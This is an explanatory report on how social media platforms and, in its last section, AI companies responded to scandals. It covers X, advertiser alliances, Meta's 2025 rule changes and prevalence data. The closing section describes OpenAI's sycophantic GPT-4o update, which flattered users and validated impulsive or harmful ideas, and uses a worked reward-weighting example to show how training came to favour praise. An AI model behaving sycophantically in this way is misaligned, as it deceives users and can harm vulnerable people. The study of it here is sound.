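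Relative to the company's size, this was a much heavier loss than Facebook or YouTube visibly suffered from any scandal between 2017 and 2021, but it did not make Musk reverse course. He had taken the company private, so public shareholders could not punish him by selling, and he was rich enough to bear the losses. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its verification badges, advertising archive and treatment of researchers, not over the cuts to moderation.

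### The end of the advertisers' alliance

Musk also targeted advertisers, who had worked together on brand safety since 2019 through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), run by the World Federation of Advertisers. Republicans in Congress came to see GARM as a cartel that deprived conservative media of money. In July 2024 the staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report, *GARM's Harm*, which the FTC later cited in a complaint. X sued the federation and several advertisers in August, and the federation closed GARM within days.

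The federation explained that GARM was a small nonprofit and that the allegations had "significantly drained its resources and finances", according to The Current. In defense of GARM's record, it said the share of advertisements appearing beside harmful or illegal content had fallen from 6.1 percent in 2020 to 1.7 percent in 2023, though this does not measure how much of that content users saw.

X lost its antitrust case against advertisers in March 2026, 19 months after GARM closed. An antitrust plaintiff has to show harm from weakened competition, and losing business is not enough. Judge Jane Boyle wrote that X's only complaint was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X" (quoted in Simpson Thacher, 2026). Simpson Thacher is the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, one of the advertisers.

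X appealed in April, according to MediaPost's *Musk Appeals Dismissal Of Ad Boycott Suit Against WFA, Others*. Yun (2026) argued in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* that the judge had defined the harm too narrowly. He wrote that when the members of a trade association bargain jointly, the harm falls on the company they bargain with, even if none of its competitors took part. The American Antitrust Institute backed neither side but asked the appeals court to distinguish more clearly between whether the plaintiff suffered the right kind of harm and whether the defendants broke the law.

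The Trump administration had more success than X by pursuing the agencies that buy advertising for their clients. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three of the largest, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018 on a common "Brand Safety Floor". Websites that fell below it, including those that supposedly carried misinformation, risked losing all their advertising. The FTC argued that agencies should compete for clients by offering different brand safety tools, and that the shared standard removed that competition and penalized political opinions.

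WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled with the FTC without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. MLex's *Havas settles with US FTC over 'brand safety' standards* (2026) reported that Havas followed on June 30. Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar order in September 2025 in connection with their merger, so the FTC had orders against all six of the biggest agencies. The orders forbid them to agree on common brand safety standards or to restrict advertising on "biased and politically motivated criteria". A judge approved the orders, but no court has tested the theory behind them, because none of the agencies fought the case to the end.

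A single company can still stop buying ads, as many did on YouTube in 2017. But advertisers usually act through agencies, and those agencies can no longer safely write a shared standard like the one platforms accepted in 2020. Any future pressure from advertisers will depend more on many companies separately making the same decision.

### The closure of CrowdTangle

In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers had depended on to track public posts since the data limits of 2018. Facebook had bought the tool in 2016 and, according to Issue One, was still describing support for independent research as critical in 2020.

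Meta said it withdrew CrowdTangle because the tool gave an incomplete picture and a newer one, the Meta Content Library, was better. CrowdTangle did have a serious limitation, since it counted reactions to posts but not how many people saw them. It had also embarrassed the company around the 2020 election, when a New York Times reporter used it to publish daily lists of the Facebook links with the most engagement, which right-wing commentators often dominated. The Content Library shows how often people viewed a post, but researchers have to apply to use it, and most commercial news organizations do not qualify.

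The closure did Meta little harm, since ordinary users had never needed CrowdTangle and advertisers did not leave over it. The EU opened an investigation in April 2024 into how Meta handled risks to elections, partly because of the planned closure. Meta reported in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that it had since given more researchers access to the library. In August 2026 the New Mexico judge in the teen-harm case went further and removed Meta's power to choose the researchers.

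### Meta's changes of January 2025

Meta had begun to relax its rules while Joe Biden was still president. In 2022 it started to accept advertisements that called the 2020 election stolen, and in 2023 it laid off many of the people who worked on misinformation and safety, according to Issue One. The larger break came on January 7, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would:

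- end its eight-year partnership with American fact-checkers and rely on Community Notes, a system borrowed from X in which users write and rate corrections;
- allow more speech on subjects such as gender and sexual identity that its hate-speech rules had restricted;
- use its software mainly to look for illegal and severe violations, and for lesser ones wait until someone complained;
- stop limiting political posts in people's feeds.

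The last change reversed Facebook's effort to show less political content, which began in 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. That effort had changed the ranking itself, but like the commitments on rules and staffing, it did not last.

Meta justified the new approach by citing errors in its earlier enforcement. In December 2024 it removed millions of posts a day, and it estimated in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. If so, Meta was wrongly removing hundreds of thousands of posts a day.

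Zuckerberg also cited the political environment after Trump's victory (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025, *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*). Trump thought the changes were "probably" a response to threats he had made against Zuckerberg, according to SPLC's *How Meta’s policy updates could encourage hate and threaten democracy*. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributed the changes to both fear of Trump and frustration with the errors. Later that January, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts.

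Meta's advertising revenue for 2025 shows no loss from any of this. The company continued to loosen its rules. It announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove material about the QAnon conspiracy theory or the left-wing Antifa movement only if it came with signs of a threat.

YouTube loosened its rules in smaller steps. In June 2023 it stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election, arguing that the rule restricted political speech without doing much to prevent violence. The New York Times later reported that in December 2024 YouTube told reviewers to leave up videos of public interest if no more than half of the content broke its rules, raising the limit from a quarter. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, promised the House Judiciary Committee that people banned under COVID-19 and election rules YouTube had since dropped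 would have a chance to return. No advertiser boycott like the one in 2017 followed.

### Meta's own figures

Meta regularly publishes the prevalence of each kind of prohibited content, meaning its estimated share of everything that people view. It has described prevalence as steady in most areas since January 2025. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is an exception:

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
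|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistaken removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers labelled the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to the detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share of views roughly tripled in a year and a half, to about two in every thousand. Readers can miss this because Meta compares each period only with the one before it. Some of the rise may come from the new labelling, but in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) Meta attributed that quarter's increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to limit the damage.

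Hate speech is harder to track because the rules changed. AFP's *Watchdog* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesman as saying that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". But prevalence counts only posts that break the current rules. If hateful posts made up 10 of every 10,000 views under the old rules, and Meta then permitted half of them, the measured figure would drop to 5 without anyone behaving differently. If views of the kinds still banned then doubled, the figure would return to 10 and appear unchanged.

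SMEX, a digital rights group, objected instead that weaker enforcement detects fewer violations and so hides the true rise. This is less persuasive, since Meta estimates prevalence using samples labelled separately from its everyday enforcement.

The improvement in accuracy is also uncertain. Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025 and cut them by more than 75 percent by that summer, but a company that removes half as many posts and is wrong just as often will also make half as many mistakes. Automated removals in the main areas Meta had relaxed did fall by about half, from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026).

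A better measure is precision, the proportion of removals that were correct. Meta first published global figures in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), giving more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram. Around one removal in ten was therefore wrong, which is within the range Meta had estimated for December 2024. By mid-2026 precision was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta almost certainly removes far fewer innocent posts than it used to, but the evidence that its decisions have become more accurate is much weaker.

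### Independent measurements

CCDH published the largest outside study in June 2026. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, from the six months before and the six months after the change, and used AI models to sort them. Its headline finding was that violent threats had quadrupled.

The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so threats grew much less as a share of comments than in number. The counts come from Ynetnews and from Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

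| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

A comment was only slightly more likely to be abusive than before. As a share of comments, bullying did not increase, but threats and hate rose by about two-thirds. The raw numbers matter more for the politicians, since someone who receives four times as many death threats is no better off just because ordinary comments have multiplied too. Meta's decision to show people more politics probably produced some of the extra comments, and the first months of a new and divisive presidency probably produced many as well. The study had no comparison group that could separate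 the two effects.

In CCDH's manual checks, the AI models were correct about 79 percent of the time, so the exact counts are unreliable. The trend still holds if the models erred equally often in both periods. Meta told AFP it could not address the claims because it had not seen the report before publication. WIRED found that Meta had received examples of the comments in advance, and many of them reportedly disappeared shortly before the study came out.

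Smaller studies had similar findings. One, described by The Jerusalem Post, found that antisemitic comments aimed at a group of members of Congress rose from 6.5 a day to nearly 30 after February 4, 2025, though it covered only the period to early April. In January and February 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram that it considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 7 percent of them, according to Israel National News (2026). The low removal rate is serious because the company now relies more on users' complaints, but the League chose the items and there was no similar test from before 2025 for comparison.

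The user survey is much weaker evidence. UltraViolet and two other advocacy groups surveyed 7,000 active users, mainly women and LGBTQ people, and UltraViolet announced the results in *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025). Particle News' *Meta Policy Rollbacks Fuel Surge in Hate Speech and User Safety Fears* reported that 92 percent felt less protected from harmful content and 66 percent had seen hateful material. The sample does not represent Meta's users as a whole, though these were the people most likely to notice if hostility toward them increased. Respondents also knew about the new rules, which could have made them feel less safe even if their feeds had not changed.

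### Two explanations for the withdrawals

Critics believe that the commitments were always about reputation. Facebook added rules when journalists and mostly Democratic politicians were attacking it for doing too little, and dropped them when Republicans who thought it did too much gained power. The timing and content of the January 2025 changes fit this view well. An error rate is a reason to make moderation software more cautious, but it does not explain permitting new kinds of insult or ending fact-checks only in the United States.

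Defenders reply that the old system was harmful. If even one removal in ten was wrong, moderators were silencing many people who had broken no rules, and no newspaper campaigned for them. Many conservatives also thought "misinformation" had become a label for opinions moderators disliked. In August 2024, before the election, Zuckerberg told the House Judiciary Committee that Biden administration officials had pressed Facebook to take down posts about COVID-19, including jokes, and that he regretted not objecting more openly.

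His letter supports the defenders' complaint about the old rules, but it also helps the critics. Meta gave way to one administration's pressure and then announced a reversal just before the next one took office, so it was responding to political power both times. But politics cannot explain all the changes. Meta's 2023 layoffs came when much of the industry was cutting costs, and Musk made his changes at X under a Democratic president and at great expense.

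### Measures that stayed in place

Meta kept most of its protections for children. It still searches proactively for bullying and similar material to hide it from teenagers, though for adults it now relies more on complaints. Its reports of child sexual exploitation to the national clearinghouse rose from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.6 million in the fourth. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and Republican and Democratic attorneys general were jointly suing Meta over teenagers' safety.

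The privacy program the Federal Trade Commission ordered in 2019 still binds Meta, which has also kept the main limits on developers' access to data.

Fact-checking continues outside the United States, but with less protection. Meta's program covers more than 100 countries, and AFP alone was still working for it in 26 languages in June 2026. In a report to the EU updated that month, Meta (2026) said it was continuing to "evaluate the applicability" of its European practices in line with its January 2025 announcement. It has also asked its Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, for advice on expanding Community Notes to other countries.

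## What the platform cases have in common and where they differ

Facebook and YouTube responded to every scandal described so far, but some responses took days and others years, and many of the changes did not last.

| Case | Who applied pressure | Time to first response | What changed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in Myanmar | Local researchers from 2013; UN investigators, journalists and US senators in 2018 | About five years from the first warnings; the same day as the UN report | Rules and staffing | Weaker: Meta loosened its hate-speech rules in 2025 |
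| Advertisements on extremist videos, 2017 | Advertisers and the British government | Under a week from the big withdrawals | Rules and staffing; defaults for advertisers | Advertisers still had the placement controls about six years later |
| Conspiracy videos on YouTube, 2017–2019 | Journalists, researchers and politicians | About two years | Rules and staffing, applied through the ranking | Worldwide by 2021; outsiders cannot check its present strength |
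| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Journalists, politicians and the FTC | About three weeks to the main data limits | Limits on access to data; later a privacy program | The main limits stand, and the FTC's order still binds Meta |
| Facebook's news feed, 2018–2021 | Critics of its role in US politics; its own staff | 14 months from the 2016 election | Ranking objective | Meta stopped limiting political posts in 2025 |
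| Advertisers' boycott of Facebook, 2020 | Civil rights groups and about 1,000 advertisers | Weeks | Rules and staffing | Weaker since 2025 |
| Haugen's disclosures, 2021 | Journalists and Congress | Within a month | Features, mostly optional | "Take a Break" had gone by 2025 |
| Harm to teenagers, 2021–2026 | State attorneys general, families and juries | Nearly three years from the first investigation to Teen Accounts | Features and defaults | Under court order, with some changes not yet due |

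The times are only roughly comparable, because some run from a private warning and others from a news story. The changes in the last row are also mostly promises, not results. Meta has four months to offer teenagers a non-personalized feed, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), so its deadline is around late December. It has no deadline for the changes that a New Mexico judge ordered, and it has said it will appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

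When customers or politicians got angry, the companies usually added rules, staff or optional tools within weeks. Stricter defaults for teenagers came only after most states had sued. Ranking objectives changed least. Facebook changed its objective in 2018, but the new measure also served its business, and the company later withdrew the changes for political posts. In these cases, bad publicity alone never led to a lasting change in what a whole feed was built to increase.

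YouTube's decision to recommend less borderline content is the main counterexample. No law required it, and it changed recommendations in every country. But it affected only a tiny share of viewing. Bad publicity can evidently change a ranking system's results when the company loses little by it.

The companies often announced changes to their algorithms, but these didn't necessarily change what their ranking maximized. Taylor and Hoffmann, in *Industry Responses to Computational Propaganda and Social Media Manipulation*, sorted 73 announcements and news reports about six internet companies from November 2016 to April 2018. Changes to algorithms or the use of AI came up in 31 of them, second only to the enforcement of existing rules, which came up in 37. But the algorithm and AI category combined pushing down poor-quality news with using software to find spam and abuse, and a company can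 do a great deal of both without changing its ranking goal.

### Does bad press change the rules?

Eight well-known cases can't establish how platforms respond to criticism in general. Nahema Marchal and six colleagues tested this in *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance*, which appeared in the journal *Political Communication*. One of the six, Katzenbach (2024), in *New Article about 17Y of Platform Governance Changes and Media Reporting*, believed it was the first attempt to measure the effect on a large scale. The researchers worked in four steps:

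1. They collected news stories from 26 American and British outlets, published between 2005 and the start of 2021, and kept 19,560 that named Facebook, Twitter or YouTube in the headline.
2. They trained software on sentences they had labelled by hand, and used it to judge whether each story criticized the platform. It was right about 80 percent of the time. About a third of the stories were negative.
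3. From an archive of old policy documents, they identified 252 substantial changes between 2007 and early 2021: 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube.
4. They added up the negative stories about each platform since its last policy change, and tested whether a higher total made the next change come sooner. After each change the count went back to zero.

It did. Each additional unit of accumulated criticism raised the chance of a policy change by 6 percent. That means 6 percent of the existing chance, so the effect of one unit is small. YouTube's 36 changes in about 14 years give it roughly a 5 percent chance of a change in an average week. Ten more units of criticism would raise that to

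5% × 1.06¹⁰ = 9%.

The effect was strongest in the first three months after a platform's previous change and lasted about 32 weeks. Marchal and her colleagues allowed for news of regulatory action, changes at competing platforms and the amount of other coverage. They also looked for signs that policy changes were causing the bad press, and found none. The study still can't prove that the criticism caused the changes, because something else, such as an election, could have produced both.

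The study also measures only changes in published documents. It counts loosened rules the same way as tightened ones, so it would have counted Meta's loosening of its rules in 2025 as a change. For YouTube, it covered only the terms of service and the privacy policy. It would therefore have missed YouTube's 2019 change to recommendations, as well as the reviewers Facebook hired for Myanmar and the weights in Facebook's news feed. The study is good evidence that new wording follows bad press, but it does not test whether anything changed for users.

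Advocates of regulation have taken frequent rule changes as a sign of failure. Decode Democracy's *All Change, No Fix* (2021) counted 321 policy changes at nine platforms between August 2019 and January 2021, including 110 at Facebook. More than a third of the 321 concerned elections and other civic matters. The group, which campaigned for a federal law on online political advertising, concluded that platforms reacted to crises instead of preparing for them. As evidence, it noted that Facebook made 27 of its 33 changes on civic matters after the presidential primaries had begun.

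The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company has more election problems in an election year. The total also depends heavily on the method. Decode Democracy worked from press releases and news reports, and included prominent cases of a platform enforcing an existing rule. It found about six changes a month at Facebook, while Marchal's team found fewer than one a month over a longer period. Some changes canceled earlier ones. For example, Facebook banned advertisements for hand sanitizer in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and lifted the ban in August. A count of 321 shows that the platforms were busy, but it is little evidence of whether users were safer.

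### Shocks and exceptions

A theory from before these scandals helps explain why so much activity changed so little. *Public Platforms* (Ananny and Gillespie, 2016) describes a cycle that begins when an incident shocks the public by exposing how a platform works. Outrage follows, and the company makes an exception to its normal practice. The exception applies only in certain circumstances, usually on the company's terms, and the company can quietly undo it later.

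Their main example was Uber, whose ride-hailing software raises fares when demand is high. Fares reportedly more than doubled after Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's subway in 2012. After complaints, Uber suspended the increases there and gave up its share of the fares, which reportedly cost it $100,000. In 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap its prices in emergencies, and it extended the cap nationwide. The cap did not apply in Australia, so when people fled an armed hostage-taker in Sydney that December, fares rose to as much as four times the usual level.

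Ananny and Gillespie suspected that Uber had chosen a cap it would rarely reach. They also argued that an exception can strengthen the rule it departs from. When people debate fares during a hurricane, they take for granted that Uber may raise them on an ordinary day.

Several of the later cases follow this course. Facebook's 63 emergency measures around the 2020 election were temporary exceptions that the company later withdrew. YouTube's treatment of borderline content made an exception for one class of video, which implied that maximizing viewing time was acceptable for the rest. The protections for teenagers make an exception based on age.

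Cambridge Analytica fits the theory badly. Facebook restricted data access for app developers in general, and most of those restrictions have lasted. The FTC's order is also much firmer than the voluntary agreements Ananny and Gillespie had in mind. Their theory works best for changes a company makes alone that conflict with its ordinary business. Ananny's later *Public Interest and Media Infrastructures* argues that regulators should examine the exceptions platforms make and the errors they tolerate, instead of accepting promises of self-regulation.

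### Cost to revenue

If cost is what matters, companies should give in on cheap reforms and resist expensive ones. Most of the cases fit. Facebook earned almost nothing from the developers it shut out, and YouTube lost little by moving advertisements. Facebook's approach to ranking in 2020 also fits, because its staff understood that a fix could not go ahead if it noticeably reduced the company's main engagement measure.

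Over time, a chronological feed could cost Meta much more than a legal settlement. Meta (2026) told investors to expect a legal expense of about $10 billion from its agreement with the states over teenagers. That is about 5 percent of its 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. When Instagram tried mostly chronological feeds in 2020, users spent 10 percent less time there. If all of Meta's revenue fell by the same proportion, it would lose about $20 billion a year. The loss might be smaller, since advertisers would probably pay more for the remaining space, but it would recur every year.

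Cost explains only part of what the platforms did. Facebook was slow to stop rewarding angry reactions, although stopping had no measurable cost, and it knowingly accepted a fall in viewing time in 2018. Marchal and her colleagues found no evidence that a platform's profits changed how it responded to criticism, perhaps because new wording costs little even in a bad year. A new feed for American teenagers alone would cost Meta far less than $20 billion, so the company must have had other reasons for keeping the old one as their default. It may have feared that adults would demand the new feed too.

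The threat of losing users can make a platform respond quickly when those users have somewhere else to go. In January 2021, Facebook's messaging service WhatsApp told users to accept data sharing with Facebook or lose their accounts. Hundreds of thousands left for rival services, according to Decode Democracy, and about a week later the company promised not to use personal data or messages for marketing.

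### Visibility of the fix

Companies under criticism may also prefer reforms that outsiders can see. Journalists can report that Facebook has banned a general or that comments have disappeared from videos of children, but they cannot see a change in how much weight a feed's ranking gives to reshares. The timing of Facebook's announcements supports this explanation. The six that Taylor and Hoffmann listed as mentioning data protection all came in the six weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, after none in the previous 16 months.

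A company can make almost any reform visible by announcing it. Facebook publicized its new ranking measure in 2018, and YouTube summarized its work on borderline content as a single percentage. Visibility may be a better guide to which reforms disappear quietly. Few people noticed when "Take a Break" disappeared, and outsiders still don't know exactly when Facebook began most of its emergency election measures. Meta did not want to hide its January 2025 withdrawals, however, because they pleased the politicians it then needed to satisfy.

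### Legal force

Legal force explains how long reforms last better than it explains how they begin. The FTC's 2019 order still binds Meta, though public attention faded long ago, and the teen settlement has similar backing. Most of its terms last ten years, and the courts can enforce or modify them, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). But the settlement gives private citizens no new right to enforce those terms, so families will depend on their states to act.

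American law is much less help with the ranking itself, which New Mexico's judge felt unable to change. A settlement can go further because the company consents. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reported concerns that Meta had accepted terms that would not survive a constitutional challenge if a law or court imposed them. Keller sees this as a way around the First Amendment that gives the users affected, including children, no real chance to object. But the states can obtain only what the company will accept. Meta agreed to let teenagers choose a non-personalized feed and turn off autoplay, but not to make either the default. Parents can also make either change for their children.

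Marchal's study found that news of regulatory action was associated with fewer policy changes, about 13 percent fewer for each unit of such news. This seems to contradict the importance of law, but the measure counts stories about regulators, so it includes many threats that never became binding. Companies that expect a new law may also wait to see what it requires before rewriting their rules. A reform can last without a court order when it suits the company, as the limits on developers' access to data did, although the FTC later required some of those limits.

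### Fear that rivals will not follow

A company that makes its product less absorbing may lose users to competitors, a problem that both Meta and the New Mexico judge raised in 2026.

To try to solve the problem, Meta's settlement withholds about $5.3 billion. Half is released only if YouTube adopts a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks and makes a payment that matches the $5.3 billion, and the other half only if TikTok does the same. TikTok's agreement with Alabama is worth at most $300 million, and Keller calls its product commitments "pretty weak" beside Meta's, so the fear looks reasonable so far.

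Competition explains less about the earlier cases. People in Myanmar had no comparable service to switch to, yet Facebook's 2018 reforms there did not change the ranking objective. If rivals were the main obstacle, Meta should also have welcomed laws that bind the whole industry. California's law on addictive feeds applies to Meta's competitors too, but Meta sued to stop the state from enforcing it against Meta. Fear of losing users to rivals is a poor reason to fight such a law, though Meta may have had other objections, such as the law's effect on free speech.

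Marchal's results also offer little support for the idea that companies wait for each other to go first. A platform was about a third less likely to change its written rules if a competitor had changed its own in the same period. But adding a rule to the terms of service seldom drives users away, so the result may not apply to changes in ranking.

Cost and legal force together explain most of the outcomes in the table. Cost explains what the companies conceded, and legal force explains how much of it survived a change in politics. Visibility and competition help explain particular cases. With so few cases, and several causes present at once, nobody can separate the effects of the four with much confidence.

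### Objections

Famous scandals are a biased sample. A problem that a company fixes as soon as someone complains never becomes a scandal, so a list of scandals will make companies look less responsive than they are. The list is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out warnings that companies ignored without consequence. The warnings about Myanmar would be little known if the army had not attacked the Rohingya in 2017.

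Marchal's study avoids much of this problem by using ordinary news coverage as well as major scandals, and it still finds that written rules changed in response. It does not solve the problem for ranking. Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's changes to its ranking weights comes from one leak. Other platforms may have changed their ranking objectives just as often without outsiders finding out, so the finding that ranking changed least applies only to changes that outsiders could see.

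Some of the reforms might have happened without a scandal, because new laws were already coming. Taylor and Hoffmann found that most changes to the policies they examined were made to comply with existing rules, especially Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. That law took effect in May 2018, two months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. A count of policy changes that spring would mix the effects of both, and Marchal's control for news about regulators may not fully separate them.

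The objection does not hold in every case. Google changed its advertising controls within days in March 2017, though no new law forced it to. Scandals also helped bring about some of the laws, including California's privacy act. But where the objection is right, reputation looks even weaker, because the law caused reforms that companies seemed to make out of concern for their image.

A more fundamental objection is that ranking may do less harm than its critics believe. In the 2020 election experiments, chronological feeds did not detectably reduce polarization and showed users more untrustworthy material, so a company could reasonably keep engagement-based ranking. Those experiments did not study compulsive use by teenagers, where the evidence is much less reassuring. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that features such as autoplay,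 infinite scroll and recommendations had played "a very important role" in problematic use.

Even if the critics have exaggerated the harm, the cases show how a company acts when its own staff think a change would help. Facebook declined to extend its staff's 2020 ranking fix where that would have reduced engagement, and nothing in the documents suggests it did so because it thought the staff were wrong about the harm.

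## How AI companies have responded to their own scandals

A company that makes a chatbot decides what to reward when it rates the model's answers during training, and again when it chooses which of several trained versions to release. These decisions are a chatbot's closest equivalent to the ranking objective of a social media feed. Since 2025, scandals at OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI have tested whether bad publicity can change them.

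### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users immediately complained about its flattery. A chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of truth or the user's interest is called sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that one user, as a joke, asked ChatGPT about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI admitted that the update also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

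OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such a model:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes responses to it.
2. Several reward signals rate each response, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write highly rated responses and less likely to write the others.

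The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The simplest total reward is a weighted sum, like the score of a post in a feed. In this invented example, the model can answer the café question honestly or with praise.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total if thumbs-up counts 0.2 | Total if thumbs-up counts 0.5 |
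|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest doubts | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Praise | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.05 |

Moving from the lower weight to the higher one shifts training from favoring the honest answer to favoring praise. OpenAI has not published its real weights. An error in the weights can do more damage than one in a feed, because a feed only selects from what people have already written, while training changes how the model writes to everyone.

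OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before the release. It gave several candidate versions to small groups of users, who preferred the one that employees called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off. But OpenAI did not formally test for sycophancy before launches, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". Facebook had similarly put engagement first when it limited its ranking fix in 2020.

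### What OpenAI fixed

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. None of the social media platforms had undone a harmful change to its main product so quickly. The pressure came almost entirely from users who were annoyed or amused, and OpenAI could give in easily because it had an older version ready.

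That older version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the March update was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. That version remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

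The table sorts OpenAI's main changes by kind, treating the training rewards as the equivalent of the ranking objective.

| Change | Date | Kind of reform |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the update | April 2025 | Training objective, in part |
| Sycophancy and other faults of behavior can block a release, even if users like the new version | Promised May 2025 | Rules and staffing |
| OpenAI changes how it uses feedback in training | By August 2025 | Training objective |
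| ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions | August 2025 | Features and defaults |

The third change, to how OpenAI uses feedback, is the most important. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Three months later it said it had changed how it uses feedback. Outsiders can't check the new weighting, but in October 2025 psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

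OpenAI still wants people to come back to ChatGPT. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for. The company also tracks whether they return "daily, weekly, or monthly" as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A person might return every day because the answers are good or because they have come to depend on a chatbot that always agrees with them, and the return rate is the same in both cases.

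In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model because of the scandal, but it still needed its audience to grow.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

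When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users campaigned on X under the hashtag #Keep4o to get the old model back. They praised GPT-4o's tone and emotional responsiveness, VentureBeat reported. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analyzed nearly 1,500 posts from the week of the switch. More than 33 percent described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22 percent described it as a companion, according to Free Press Journal. The posts came from people upset enough to protest, so the percentages don't apply to ChatGPT users in general.

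OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). If that percentage refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, it comes to 800,000 people. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reported that over 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. One woman told the BBC she had cried over losing her AI husband, Barry. Several wrongful-death lawsuits had named GPT-4o by the time OpenAI withdrew it.

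Some of OpenAI's paying customers wanted the behavior that critics considered dangerous, whereas Facebook's users never campaigned for a more addictive news feed. OpenAI said these customers' feedback had "directly shaped" its next two models. It added settings for warmth and enthusiasm and a choice of personalities, such as "friendly". This can be a reasonable way to treat adults who know what they want. But a company's concern for its reputation among users can also work against safety, because the people most attached to a sycophantic model are the ones most likely to complain when the company fixes it.

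### Measurements of sycophancy and heavy use

The protest fits what researchers have found in experiments. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that chooses the version users prefer will therefore tend to choose the sycophantic one, unless it tests for sycophancy separately.

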